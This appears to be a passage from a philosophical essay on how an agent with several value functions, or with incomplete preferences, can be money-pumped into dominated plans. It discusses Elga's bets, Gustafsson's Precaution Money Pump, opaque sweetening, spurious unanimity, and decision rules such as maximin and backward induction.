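Gustafsson objects that this agent treats each offer as if no other offer would follow. Rabinowicz suggested in correspondence that the agent could instead be confident, though mistaken, that it will keep B. It then has a reason, on one of its rankings, to give up A. Gustafsson replies that the amended example still faces his main argument, because the irrationality of the series never steers the agent away from completing it.

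This is a good argument against a requirement that could never guide anyone, but it leaves open where the mistake was. For the single-souring tree, Gustafsson says it was the first trade. An agent that ends up with A− has reason to regret giving up A, but no reason to regret turning down B, which it does not prefer to A−.

The same test is less helpful in the dual-souring tree. An agent that chose B and then swapped it for A− will regret not choosing A. But if it had chosen A, it could have swapped that for B− and regretted not choosing B. Both first choices carry the same risk, and the agent has to make one of them. Someone who accepts the Principle of Rational Decomposition, and finds no fault with any particular choice, can then blame only the agent's preferences. Gustafsson is willing to blame them, since he argues that rational preferences have no gaps. For idealized values, the mistake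 would then be letting the agent act on several value functions without a weighting between them.

### Philosophers who accept the loss

Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld allow a rational person to refuse both bets. Elga quotes Levi as holding that when several probabilities are permissible, a rational agent need not use the same one in two different decisions. Elga finds two reasons for this view in Levi's work. Levi thought it followed from allowing indeterminate probabilities at all, and that denying it would impose "an excessive rigidity" on people's judgments over time.

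The worry about rigidity is reasonable for decisions that are years apart. It has less force when someone announces two bets together and offers the second right after the first. Avoiding the loss also requires very little rigidity. A person who refuses bet A only has to accept bet B, as anyone who put the chance of rain above 40% would, and she can do that without settling on a particular probability.

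Seidenfeld discusses General George C. Marshall's reputed definition of a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1:2. If that means risking one dollar to win two, a person who took both sides would be certain of a profit. Seidenfeld was unsure whether refusing showed cowardice but was "sure that cowards may be rational". According to Elga, Seidenfeld's theory does not always allow an agent to refuse both bets, because some versions of its further "security rule" for settling open choices would require the agent to accept at least one. Caution may excuse someone who refuses two gambles, but it is harder to see how it could excuse an agent that trades A for B and then B for A−, since each trade is a sure loss according to one of its value functions.

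Sarah Moss denies that refusing both bets is always irrational. On her account, a person with imprecise probabilities can act on one of the probability functions in their set and later change their mind about which one to act on. Refusing both bets may be reasonable if the person changed their mind between them, but not otherwise. Applied to values, her account would describe an agent that acts on v1 when it gives up A and on v2 when it gives up B. This may excuse a person who has really had second thoughts, but if an agent switches between its functions for no reason, calling the switch a change of mind does little to excuse the loss.

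The fullest defence of accepting the loss comes from Yan, in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*. Yan begins with three principles, each of which sounds plausible:

- It is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will turn out worse than another available series than to make one without this fault.
- If one series is more rational than another, some of the individual choices in them must also differ in how rational they are.
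- When only values matter, one option can be more rational than another only if the comparison between the options now available favours it.

Yan proves that these principles contradict each other. We can adapt the proof to the outcomes used here with two agents that must each choose between B, worth (15, 0), and A−, worth (9, 9). The first agent earlier chose B over A. If it now takes A−, it will end up with less on both functions than if it had taken A, so it should keep B. The second agent earlier chose A− over an improved B worth (16, 1). If it now takes the ordinary B, it will end up with less on both functions than if it had taken the improved B, so it should keep A−. Each agent's first choice is the same whether it then stays or switches, so the difference in rationality between staying and switching must come from the last choice. But both agents have the same options in that choice,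 and a comparison between those options cannot favour B for one agent and A− for the other.

Yan keeps the second and third principles and gives up the first. An agent can therefore put itself through a money pump "without being less rational for it". Yan keeps the third principle mainly because counting options already given up looks like the sunk cost fallacy. In an example Yan takes from David Ramsay Steele, Hillary has paid for half of a canal. The money she has spent gives her no reason to finish it, and she should decide as she would if the half-finished canal were a natural feature of the landscape.

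However, the sunk cost fallacy is normally a mistake because it leads people to choose the worse of the options they have left. An agent that keeps B because it once gave up A is not choosing the worse option, since its value functions share no verdict on B versus A−. Yan replies to this objection that the agent may use past options to settle such a choice, but that rationality does not require it to. If finishing the canal and abandoning it were equally good, Hillary could base her decision on her past spending, but she could also ignore it.

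Yan also compares the agent at different times to different people. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Most game theorists regard mutual defection as rational. Gustafsson had already answered a similar comparison by Brian Hedden, pointing out that the prisoner's dilemma depends on the players having different preferences, whereas the money-pumped agent has the same preferences throughout and knows what it did earlier, so it should have no trouble coordinating with itself.

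Yan's version avoids part of this answer. In it, two parents want the same things for their child. One chooses A or B, and the other either keeps that choice or switches to a worse version of the alternative. Neither parent can get an outcome she prefers by changing only her own decision, even if the second parent knows what the first chose. Yan concludes that neither is irrational if the child ends up with A−.

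But the parents are in a much better position than the prisoners. A prisoner who has agreed to cooperate would still prefer to defect. If the parents agreed to stay with whatever the first of them chose, neither would prefer to break the agreement, and the child could not end up with A− or B−. Yan sets aside the possibility that a single agent could commit itself this way, but expects most people would advise someone in the agent's position to choose A or B and stick with it.

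### Could a better rule avoid the loss?

Other critics dispute Elga's argument without defending the person who refuses both bets. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler argues that Elga has not justified his premise that a rational agent must accept at least one bet. The agent never chooses between taking both bets and taking neither, so the usual ban on choosing a dominated option does not establish the premise. Chandler also argues that Elga has not shown that every rule for imprecise probabilities violates the premise.

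Chandler then proposes a weaker premise, which applies only to an agent that knows its own probabilities, is certain it will choose rationally later, expects its opinion about H to stay the same, and will remember what it chose. If such an agent follows maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expected values, it will accept at least one bet. Chandler proves that E-admissibility and maximality can still permit an agent that meets these conditions to refuse both.

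The proof uses one probability function that makes H certainly true and another that makes it certainly false, so the payoffs are the same as in the landowner's two projects. Suppose the landowner's agent thinks it has a 50% chance of accepting project B, whatever it does about project A. Its expected results are as follows.

| First choice | Expected value on v1 | Expected value on v2 |
|---|---|---|
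| Accept project A | −2.5 | 10 |
| Decline project A | 7.5 | −5 |

The functions disagree about project A, so the agent may decline it. When project B arrives, v2 ranks it below doing nothing, so the agent may decline that too. Chandler's calculation gives v2's figures where the proof needs v1's, but the conclusion holds. Chandler defends imprecise probabilities in general, but the rules that fail even the weaker test include the most natural ones for an agent that acts on shared verdicts. Chandler does not argue that the weaker premise is true.

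According to Mahtani, Bradley and Steele also use maximin to answer Elga, and so deny that imprecise probabilities leave a person without an acceptable rule. In the two-project case, an agent that follows maximin and has accepted project A will also accept project B, because accepting guarantees at least 5 on each function while declining would leave v1 at −10. If it has declined project A, it will also decline project B, because accepting would put v2 at −10 while declining leaves both functions at 0. The agent can therefore predict that it will do either both projects or neither, and it chooses both. Mahtani reports that Elga has accepted this reasoning and now objects to maximin itself.

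Maximin is less suitable for value functions than for probabilities. When a person is uncertain about rain, all the possible results are in dollars, so we can say which is lowest. But two idealizations of someone's values may have no common scale. If we add 20 to every v2 score, v2 still ranks the options in the same order and by the same margins, but doing neither project is now worth (0, 20), project A alone (−10, 35), project B alone (15, 10) and both (5, 25). Although the landowner's values have not changed, an agent that uses maximin and looks ahead will now decline project A and accept project B, because the lowest score for that plan is 10 and the lowest score for doing both is only 5.

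Mahtani denies that foresight explains why refusing both bets is irrational. Suppose someone's probability for rain ranges from 10% to 80%, and she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. She will reliably buy it at 5 cents and refuse it at 90 cents. At 45 cents she may waver, and may decide on a whim or by a coin toss. Mahtani compares her to someone who must say whether a large jar holds at least 150 sweets and could easily have given the opposite answer.

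Such a person cannot predict what she will do about bet B, so she cannot treat her decision about bet A as a choice between both bets and neither. Mahtani thinks the real puzzle is why a reasonable person's unstable choices become coordinated when the two bets are offered together. She says Sequence, or a requirement to make a plan and keep to it, could in principle explain this if someone can answer Elga's objections.

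This is a convincing account of people, but the designer of an agent can decide in advance how it will act when its value functions disagree. Its choices would then be predictable, and Mahtani's objection to foresight would no longer apply. An agent that always accepts the latest offer when its functions disagree is predictable, but it will still trade A for B and then B for A− if it considers each offer without looking ahead.

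### Choosing a rule for someone else

Yan does not think the agent is less rational for ending up with A−, but describes such outcomes as possibly "unfortunate and even avoidable". The agent's designer still has a strong reason to avoid them, because both value functions rank A− below A whether or not the agent's choices were irrational.

The designer is also in a different position from the agent. Chandler was right that a person facing Elga's bets never chooses directly between taking both and taking neither. But a designer who knew that the agent would face those bets could make that choice by deciding which rule to give it. Picking a rule that leads to a dominated plan would then be an ordinary mistake in a single decision, and the designer would not need to know which of the agent's later choices was wrong. Yan's defence of the agent also doesn't count against building it differently.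 If an agent is permitted to use the options it has given up to settle a disputed choice, a designer is permitted to build one that always does.

In practice, the designer will not know which offers are coming. Suppose the agent might start with A and face the single-souring trades, which lead to A−, or start with A− and face the same trades in reverse. Refusing every disputed trade works well in the first case and badly in the second, and accepting every disputed trade does the opposite. A rule that accepted the trades only when they led from A− to A would do at least as well as either policy in both cases, on both value functions. To follow this rule, the agent would have to compare what it has at the start with what it would have after the whole series of trades.

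## What changes when chance or new information comes between the choices?

In the trades and projects considered so far, the agent knew where each series of choices would end. Often it can't know this, because a lottery or news comes between one choice and the next. It then has to compare plans by their expected value. Every value function may give one plan a higher expected value than another, even though the functions disagree about each choice the agent will face.

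### Following one's favourite moral theory

A person who is unsure which moral theory is correct is in much the same position as an agent with several value functions. One simple rule, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory she finds most credible. Like acting on shared verdicts, this avoids comparing a gain on one theory with a loss on another. Gustafsson helped to defend the rule in 2014 but argues against it in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* (2022).

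Gustafsson imagines someone who gives two theories, T1 and T2, a 50% chance each. She is about to read a new paper with a strong argument for one of them, and she thinks the paper is equally likely to support either one. It will raise her confidence in the theory it supports to ½ + ε, where ε is less than ¼. She will then choose between going up and going down. The table gives the value of each option, first according to T1, then according to T2.

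| The paper supports | Up | Down | My Favourite Theory prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | (5, 1) | (4, 4) | Up |
| T2 | (1, 5) | (4, 4) | Up |

The rule tells her to go up in both cases, because the theory she then favours gives going up a value of 5 and going down a value of 4. But suppose she evaluates this plan before reading the paper. If T1 is correct, the paper is somewhat more likely to support it, with probability ½ + ε. On T1, the plan of going up in both cases therefore has an expected value of

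5(½ + ε) + 1(½ − ε) = 3 + 4ε.

The pay-offs are symmetrical, so the plan the rule leads her to is also worth 3 + 4ε on T2. Going down in both cases is worth 4 on each theory, which is more than 3 + 4ε because ε is below ¼. If ε is 0.1, the rule leads her to a plan worth 3.4 instead of 4. She can see before she opens the paper that following the rule will give her less expected value than going down in both cases, whichever theory is correct.

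Because it may seem strange that the options depend on what the paper argues, Gustafsson gives a longer version in which a random event unconnected with the paper decides how much each theory has at stake. The rule then leads to a plan worth 5 + 3ε on each theory, where ε is below ⅓, although always going down is worth 6. He also shows that several other rules that avoid comparing values across theories, including choosing the option most likely to be right, fail in the same way.

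### A coin toss before the choice

We can adapt this example to shared verdicts by replacing the paper with a fair coin. Suppose the county will toss the coin to choose the landowner's contract. If it lands heads, the landowner gets a contract worth (5, 1) to rewild the estate, and if it lands tails, a contract worth (1, 5) to build housing on it. The landowner's agent can then keep the contract or exchange it for a mixed scheme worth (4, 4).

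| Plan | If heads | If tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep either contract | (5, 1) | (1, 5) | (3, 3) |
| Keep only the wild-land contract | (5, 1) | (4, 4) | (4.5, 2.5) |
| Keep only the housing contract | (4, 4) | (1, 5) | (2.5, 4.5) |
| Exchange either contract | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

Before the toss, both functions rank exchanging either contract above keeping either one, by 4 to 3. After the toss, they share no verdict. If the coin lands heads, v1 ranks keeping the contract higher and v2 ranks exchanging it higher, and if it lands tails, both rankings are reversed. Maximality permits the agent to keep whichever contract it gets. If keeping the contract is the default, the default rule requires the agent to keep it, so the agent follows the dominated plan.

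On both functions, binding the agent in advance to exchange the contract would be worth a loss of almost 1 in value. With a loss of 0.9, for instance, exchanging is still worth 3.1 on each function. But once the coin has landed, one of the two functions ranks breaking that arrangement above honouring it.

The expected value of keeping either contract is exactly 3, because the coin carries no information about which function is right. This makes the example simpler than Gustafsson's. He has to defend using ½ + ε instead of ½ for the chance that the paper supports the correct theory, whereas here the chance of heads is ½ on both functions. He also objects that someone who adopted a plan at the start and kept to it would be ignoring new moral evidence, but here the coin gives the agent no such evidence to ignore.

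Unlike the agent that declined both land projects, the agent that keeps its contract makes only one choice, and one function always ranks the result above the mixed scheme. So someone who saw only the outcomes would never see the agent do worse on both functions.

That defence weakens quickly if the lottery is repeated. With 100 contracts, exchanging them all brings 400 on each function, while keeping them all brings about 300. If the agent keeps them, v1 reaches 400 only if the coin lands heads at least 75 times. The chance that either function reaches 400 is less than one in a million, so an agent that keeps them all is practically certain to end up with less on both functions than if it had exchanged them.

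### The box with the extra money

Philosophers disagree about whether someone with incomplete preferences should follow this kind of agreement about expected value. Much of the debate concerns opaque sweetening, a puzzle from *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010). Two prizes are placed in separate closed boxes, with a coin toss determining which prize goes in which box. Someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box, and you may take either box. You have a preferential gap between the prizes, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't close it.

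The traveller's two holidays can serve as the prizes, with $50 in place of the dollar.

| Box | If heads | If tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Scuba and $50 (10, 2) | Safari and $50 (2, 10) | (6, 6) |
| Left | Safari (1, 9) | Scuba (9, 1) | (5, 5) |

Both functions rank the right box higher while the boxes are closed. If the traveller could see inside them, the functions would rank the boxes in opposite orders, whichever way the coin had landed.

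Hare saw good arguments on both sides and worked out a theory for each. One argument for allowing either box is that the traveller knows she would have no preference between them if she were fully informed, and she may surely defer to that better-informed self. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend the same answer with a principle they call Competitiveness. It permits an act if, however things turn out, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. The left box passes this test because a safari alone is no worse than scuba with $50, and scuba alone is no worse than a safari with $50.

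On the other side, Hare points out that the money is a reason to take the right box and that nothing the chooser knows favours the left one. Bales and colleagues reply that counting reasons this way can go badly wrong. In their example, the prizes are vouchers for a suit shop and a casual-clothes shop, with a dollar again in the right box. If the coin lands heads, the left box holds the casual voucher and a charity adds a free suit to each box. You would much rather have both casual clothes and a suit than anything else on offer. The left box gives you an even chance of getting both, so you should take it, even though the dollar in the right box is the only difference when you compare the boxes item by item.

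This shows that the value of a prize can depend on what comes with it. That dependence is less of a problem for the traveller, because the $50 adds one point on each value function whichever holiday it comes with.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that the traveller must take the right box. They first deny that she may always defer to her informed self. Suppose one gamble gives you a better prize on heads and a worse one on tails, and a second gamble does the reverse. You know that you will prefer one of them once you see how the coin lands, but you should be indifferent now.

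Their positive argument starts with an outcome that is worse in every respect than either holiday, such as a week in hospital. If a fair coin will decide between scuba and hospital, it shouldn't matter to the traveller which side of the coin brings which outcome, and the same is true of the safari and hospital. Assuming that preferences are transitive and that one can ignore cases in which two gambles give the same result, Francis and Gustafsson prove that it then shouldn't matter for scuba and the safari either. The traveller should therefore be indifferent between the left box and a box that holds scuba on heads and the safari on tails. The right box is better than this other box by $50 however the coin lands, so she should prefer it to the left box too.

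Bales and colleagues also object that the case for the right box depends on the odds. If a die put scuba in the right box on a six and the safari there otherwise, the two boxes would no longer offer the same chances of each holiday. The right box would be worth about 3.3 under v1 and 8.7 under v2, and the left about 7.7 and 2.3, so v1 would rank the left box higher and v2 the right. The odds don't have to be exactly even, since both functions rank the right box higher whenever the chance that it holds scuba is between about 44% and 56%. Outside that range, the main difference between the boxes is which holiday they are likely to contain, and v1 and v2 rank the holidays in opposite orders.

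Preferring to exchange the landowner's contract is harder to defend than the traveller's preference between the boxes. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes that a person should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The traveller meets this condition because she prefers scuba with $50 to scuba without it. But an agent that exchanges its contract is sure to get (4, 4), and the functions share no verdict between (4, 4) and either possible outcome of keeping the contract, (5, 1) or (1, 5). Lederman's principle therefore rules out preferring to exchange.

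Lederman's example has the same structure as Mira's trades, but it uses apples and oranges instead of marbles and matchsticks, and a coin decides which trade goes through. The consumer's expected gain is one apple and one orange, but only one trade will happen, and she prefers neither result to what she has. On the principle at issue, a person should not prefer a gamble to what she has unless she prefers at least one of its possible results. Lederman shows that with sufficiently rich incomplete preferences this principle conflicts with the standard axiom of Independence, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which one a person prefers. The paper develops a consistent theory that gives up Independence.

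Francis and Gustafsson reject Lederman's principle with an example about pay and holidays. One job offers $160,000 and 35 days off. Another offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days off or $200,000 with 5, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values each extra dollar as much as the last, and each extra day off as much as the last, could reasonably prefer the first job, even if she has no preference between it and either possible outcome of the second.

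Lederman's principle can also give different answers for a series of choices, depending on whether the agent considers them one at a time or together. If the landowner receives two contracts instead of one, keeping both brings (6, 6) if the coin lands heads once and tails once. Exchanging both always brings (8, 8), which both functions rank higher, so the principle no longer rules out a preference for exchanging. An agent that applied the principle to one contract at a time could keep both, even though it would be free to prefer exchanging them as a pair.

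Suppose an agent follows the default rule and its default is the left box. If the boxes stay closed, it takes the right one and expects (6, 6). If it looks inside before choosing, the functions rank the boxes differently, so it keeps the left box and expects only (5, 5). Keeping the boxes closed is therefore better on both functions, even if doing so lowers each value by almost 1. An agent that maximizes the expected value of one fixed function never has a reason of this kind to avoid free information.

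### When the idealization gives a different answer

So far the value functions have stayed the same while the agent learned something else. They could also change if a designer ran the idealization again a year later and got a different set. The short book *Preference Change* describes how this could happen without anyone making a mistake. In its example, two medical students, Doyle and Paris, both prefer medicine to physics. Both see a patient die, and neither learns anything relevant about either subject, but Doyle switches to physics and Paris does not.

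In the book's model, an experience changes a preference only if it is at least as intense as the person's commitment to that preference. If the death has an intensity of 7, it changes the mind of Doyle, whose commitment is 6, but not that of Paris, whose commitment is 8. An idealization that exposed Doyle to an experience of intensity 5 would leave the preference for medicine in place, but rerunning it with an experience of intensity 7 would reverse that preference.

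Suppose the landowner's agent holds a wood, and a neighbour offers a farm in exchange for it. Each exchange carries a fee worth 1 on every function. After the first exchange, the designer reruns the idealization and replaces both functions.

| What the agent has | Original functions | Functions after the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The wood, no fees paid | (6, 5) | (8, 10) |
| The farm, one fee paid | (9, 7) | (4, 5) |
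| The wood, two fees paid | (4, 3) | (6, 8) |

Both original functions rank the farm with one fee paid above the wood, so the agent exchanges the wood for the farm. Both new functions rank the wood with two fees paid above the farm with one fee paid, so the agent exchanges back. All four functions rank this outcome below keeping the wood from the start.

As long as the set stayed fixed, the default rule prevented such losses if the default was to keep what one has. Here, the same rule requires both exchanges if the agent considers each one separately. An agent that knew the second exchange was coming could compare the wood with the wood less two fees and refuse the first exchange. Such a loss is also worse than the runner's lie-in, which was at least the best option on the morning's ranking.

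An agent with only one value function would lose in the same way if that function reversed. Gustafsson makes the related point that adding up the values of different moral theories protects a person from the dominated plan in his example only while the exchange rates between the theories stay the same. Requiring unanimity may even help a little, because every function has to reverse before the agent will trade back. But if the functions come from the same procedure, they may well reverse together.

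An agent can't lose in this way if at least one function belongs to every version of the set, because the earlier proof still holds for that function. A designer could ensure this by keeping the old functions when adding new ones. But the functions in a larger set agree on less, so the agent would do less. And if the first run relied on a factual mistake, the function containing that mistake would keep its veto.

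### Agreement for opposite reasons

Idealization is supposed to correct both people's beliefs and their wishes, so two idealization procedures may produce different predictions as well as different values. Their results can then agree on an action because they disagree about what it will do. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls such agreement spurious and uses it to criticize the Pareto principle, which says that society should prefer one option to another if all its members do.

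Mongin imagines a poor country with an old way of life and a rich, fast-growing neighbour across the river. Everyone in the poor country wants a bridge. One group expects it to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The other group loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin thinks their unanimous wish gives an international organization no reason to pay for the bridge.

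The value function v1 represents the first group's values and v2 represents the second's, and each is paired with that group's beliefs. Not building the bridge is worth 0 on both.

| Function | Old way of life disappears | Old way of life survives | Probability that it disappears | Expected value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 10 | −10 | 90% | 8 |
| v2 | −10 | 10 | 10% | 8 |

An agent that acts only on shared verdicts will build the bridge. Now suppose a study finds evidence that is 20 times more likely if the old way of life is going to disappear. Updating on this evidence raises the probability of that disappearance from 90% to over 99% for v1 and from 10% to about 69% for v2. The bridge is now worth 9.9 on v1 and about −3.8 on v2, so the verdict is no longer shared. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would keep the bridge's value positive on v2 but make it negative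 on v1. The verdict stays shared only if the evidence favours one outcome by less than nine to one.

The verdict on the closed boxes also disappears when the traveller learns more, but v1 and v2 both support it using the same probability of heads. No shared probability would make both functions favour the bridge. If both gave the old way of life a probability p of disappearing, the bridge would be worth 20p − 10 on v1 and 10 − 20p on v2, and these can't both be positive. So at least one of the functions favours the bridge only because it uses a different probability from the other. Economists of what Mongin calls the ex post school, such as Peter Hammond, make a similar distinction. By Mongin's account, they accept unanimity under uncertainty once everyone shares the same probabilities.

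Mongin's criticism goes further, because he thinks agreement can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Two groups support it, each wanting a different one of these effects enough to put up with the other. Mongin denies that their agreement should settle the matter, since their reasons still conflict.

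The same objection would apply to the landowner's two projects, since v1 favours doing both for the sake of the marsh and v2 for the sake of the houses. But that agreement doesn't depend on a mistake, and no discovery about the projects' effects would end it. Doing both would still be better than doing neither, whichever function turned out to be right. Once the facts about the bridge are known, however, one function will rank the result of building it below not building it.

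Requiring the functions to share probabilities is a partial remedy, since they may agree on a probability only because each lacks information the other has. Mongin gives an example with an urn that holds mostly black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. Anyone who has drawn a white ball will think it unlikely, since the other person has probably drawn a black one. If both say it is unlikely, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is two and they are both wrong. If they heard each other's answers, they would infer this too. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this difficulty "complementary ignorance". Two idealization procedures given different books could agree in this way, so a designer would want to pool their evidence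 before comparing their verdicts.

Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, suggests counting only preferences that remain stable in the long run as people learn more. This would exclude the agreement about the bridge, but an agent that acts on its current shared verdicts has an incentive to act on that agreement before the evidence arrives. If it waits for a conclusive study, the functions will disagree and it will leave the bridge unbuilt, which is worth 0. Building at once has an expected value of 8 on both functions, so both rank starting work before the study is finished above waiting. If the study then shows that the old way of life will disappear, v2 will rank taking the bridge down above leaving it up, v1 will rank leaving it up higher, and the bridge will stay under the default rule.

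## Does looking ahead solve the problem?

Many of the losses described so far happened to agents that treated each choice as if it were the last. An agent that knows which choices are coming can instead use backward induction. It predicts what it would do at the last choice, uses that prediction to decide what to do at the choice before, and works back to the present. Whether this helps depends on which rule the agent follows when its value functions disagree.

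### Foresight under the default rule

Suppose the landowner's agent follows the default rule and looks ahead. Accepting project B would move it from (−10, 15) to (5, 5) if it had accepted project A, and from (0, 0) to (15, −10) if it had declined A. v2 ranks the result lower in both cases, so the agent predicts that it will decline B whatever it does about A. Its choice about A is therefore between (−10, 15) and (0, 0). Since v1 ranks accepting lower, the agent declines A and ends at (0, 0), as it did without foresight.

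Looking ahead does help in the earlier case, where A turns into B, and B later turns into A−, unless the agent acts. An agent that looks ahead predicts that it will let B turn into A−, so it compares keeping A with ending up with A−, and both functions favour keeping A. Acting now removes the second choice, so the prediction changes only the expected result of not acting. In the two-project case, the agent expects to decline B whatever it chooses now, so the prediction makes no difference.

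Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a similar contrast for agents whose preferences run in a circle. Such an agent prefers y to x, z to y and x to z. It starts with x, and an exploiter offers it these three swaps in turn, each for a small fee. If a refusal ends the dealings, the agent foresees that it would accept the third swap if it got that far, and would then be back at x, having paid three fees. It therefore refuses the second swap and keeps y, having paid one fee. Now suppose the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses, until it has made three offers in all. The agent will accept the last offer, whatever it is, so refusing an earlier one only leaves it one step further back in the circle. It therefore accepts all three swaps and pays three fees to get back to x.

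Verdicts shared by all the functions never form a cycle, but verdicts shared by nearly all of them can. Rabinowicz describes 100 options and 100 rankings of them, in which 99 rankings put each option below the next and 99 put the last below the first. Foresight is equally useless to the agent that needed only nine of its ten functions to agree, and accepted ten trades that together lowered every function by a point. It would accept the tenth trade whatever it had done before, so its reasons for accepting the ninth are unchanged, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier trade.

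### Maximin and its price

An agent that follows maximin and looks ahead does both projects, because it foresees that it would accept B only if it had accepted A. Elga overlooked this in a footnote to his 2010 paper, where he wrote that a rule of this kind, proposed by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, often allows a person to refuse both bets. He withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) and credited Seidenfeld, who had pressed closely related points by email. The corrected argument requires the agent to know that it follows maximin, and to expect that it would return to maximin even if it broke the rule now.

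Elga also notes that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose the traveller can go to the lake, worth (4, 4), or take a closed box containing either scuba or a safari, each with $50, chosen by a fair coin toss. The box has an expected value of (6, 6), so she takes it. If she looks inside first, she will find a holiday worth (10, 2) or (2, 10). Either way its lowest value is 2, so she goes to the lake. She would give up almost two points on each function to keep the box closed. The default rule had the same defect when she chose between two closed boxes, so this is no reason to prefer it to maximin.

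A more serious obstacle is the need for a common scale, which two idealizations of someone's values may lack. Measuring every outcome as a gain or loss relative to doing nothing avoids this problem in the two-project case, because the agent does both projects whatever positive number we multiply v2's gains and losses by. But it doesn't work in general. For example, a gain of (2, 2) has a higher minimum than a gain of (4, 1). If we measure v2 in units a tenth of the size, the gains become (2, 20) and (4, 10), and the second has the higher minimum.

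### Predicting a choice that could go either way

Maximality needs no common scale, but it often leaves an agent unable to predict its own behaviour. In the single-souring pump, for example, maximality permits an agent that has traded A for B to keep B or take A−. Gustafsson points out that it is then unclear how the agent should take the second choice into account when making the first.

One way to continue is to work through the tree once for each way the later choice might go. If the agent will take A−, it should keep A. If it will keep B, it may either keep A or trade it. Each answer avoids the loss if the prediction is correct, but maximality doesn't require the agent to act as predicted. This method can also fail when the predictions are correct. In the dual-souring pump, suppose the agent will swap whichever of A and B it chooses first. Its first choice is then between B−, worth (14,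 −1), and A−, worth (9, 9). The functions disagree about which is better, so the agent may pick either one and end up with a dominated plan that it foresaw.

*Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence for Single Agent* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) briefly describes another method, which Seidenfeld suggested. The agent treats its own future choice as a chance event about which it knows nothing. This works only with a decision rule that can represent complete ignorance.

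Gustafsson proposes a cautious method instead, precautionary backward induction. For each option, the agent lists every outcome it might reach through later choices that are not irrational. It must not choose an option X over an option Y if both of these conditions hold:

- Something X might lead to is worse than something Y might lead to.
- Nothing Y might lead to is worse than anything X might lead to.

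In the single-souring pump, trading might lead to B or A−, while not trading leads to A. A− is worse than A, and A is not worse than either B or A−, so the agent must keep A. The method also helps with the two projects if the agent follows maximality. Declining project A might lead to (0, 0), which is worse than the (5, 5) that accepting might lead to. Accepting might lead to (−10, 15) or (5, 5), and neither is worse on both functions than anything declining might lead to. The agent must therefore accept project A, and it avoids the dominated plan whatever it does about project B.

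### How caution can lead to a loss

Gustafsson designed the Precaution Money Pump to exploit agents that reason this cautiously. Suppose A is worth (10, 3), and its soured versions A− and A−− are worth (9, 2) and (8, 1). B is worth (2, 10) and B− is worth (1, 9). The function v1 ranks every version of A above every version of B, and v2 ranks them the other way round. The agent starts with A and knows that it will receive up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series, and declining all four leaves it with A.

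| Offer | If it accepts | If it declines | What the cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− (9, 2) | Offer 2 | Accepts |
| 2 | A−− (8, 1) | Offer 3 | May do either |
| 3 | B (2, 10) | Offer 4 | Accepts |
| 4 | B− (1, 9) | A (10, 3) | May do either |

At the fourth offer, v1 ranks A higher and v2 ranks B− higher, so the agent might end up with either. Declining the third offer therefore risks B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything better than B on both functions, so the agent would accept B. At the second offer, it therefore faces a choice between A−− and B. The functions rank these differently, so it might take either. Declining the first offer then risks A−−, which is worse than A−, and the only alternative, B, isn't better than A− on both functions. The agent therefore accepts A− and loses a point on each function, although it could have kept A by declining every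 offer.

The loss can be much larger than one point. The reasoning still works if A− is worth (3, −4) and A−− is worth (2.5, −4.5), because v1 ranks both of these above B. A cautious agent would then give up 7 points on each function to avoid a danger that comes only from its own later choices.

Rabinowicz describes a common objection to backward induction that might seem to apply here. An agent that has already broken its rule has some reason to doubt that it will follow the rule later, and this agent can reach the second offer only by breaking its rule. Gustafsson answers with a version of the argument that assumes the agent trusts itself only at nodes it can reach without a mistake. If it could reach all four offers without a mistake, it would trust itself at each of them, and declining the third to reach the fourth would then be a mistake. So it cannot reach the fourth offer without a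 mistake. The same reasoning, repeated for the earlier offers, shows that it must accept the first.

### What a defender of gaps can reject

Gustafsson uses the pump to argue that rational preferences have no gaps. He lists ten principles that the argument needs. The table combines two that concern small losses.

| Principle | What it says |
|---|---|
| Small losses | A gap remains after a small enough loss on either option. |
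| Backward induction | An agent should choose in the light of what it would rationally do later. |
| Separability | A choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on options already given up. |
| Future-choice independence | Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact does later. |
| Single sourings | Giving up A for a choice between B and A−, and then taking A−, is irrational as a series. |
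| Rational decomposition | If the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational series contains an irrational choice. |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay for something one knew one could keep for free. |
| Preferential invulnerability | Preferences are irrational if they would force an otherwise rational agent to do this in some possible situation. |
| Possibility | An agent could face the Precaution Money Pump. |

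The principle about small losses is hard to reject for an agent with several value functions. If v1 ranks A above B and v2 ranks B above A, a loss smaller than either margin of preference leaves the disagreement in place. The pump also needs only four offers, so it is not promising to deny that it could arise.

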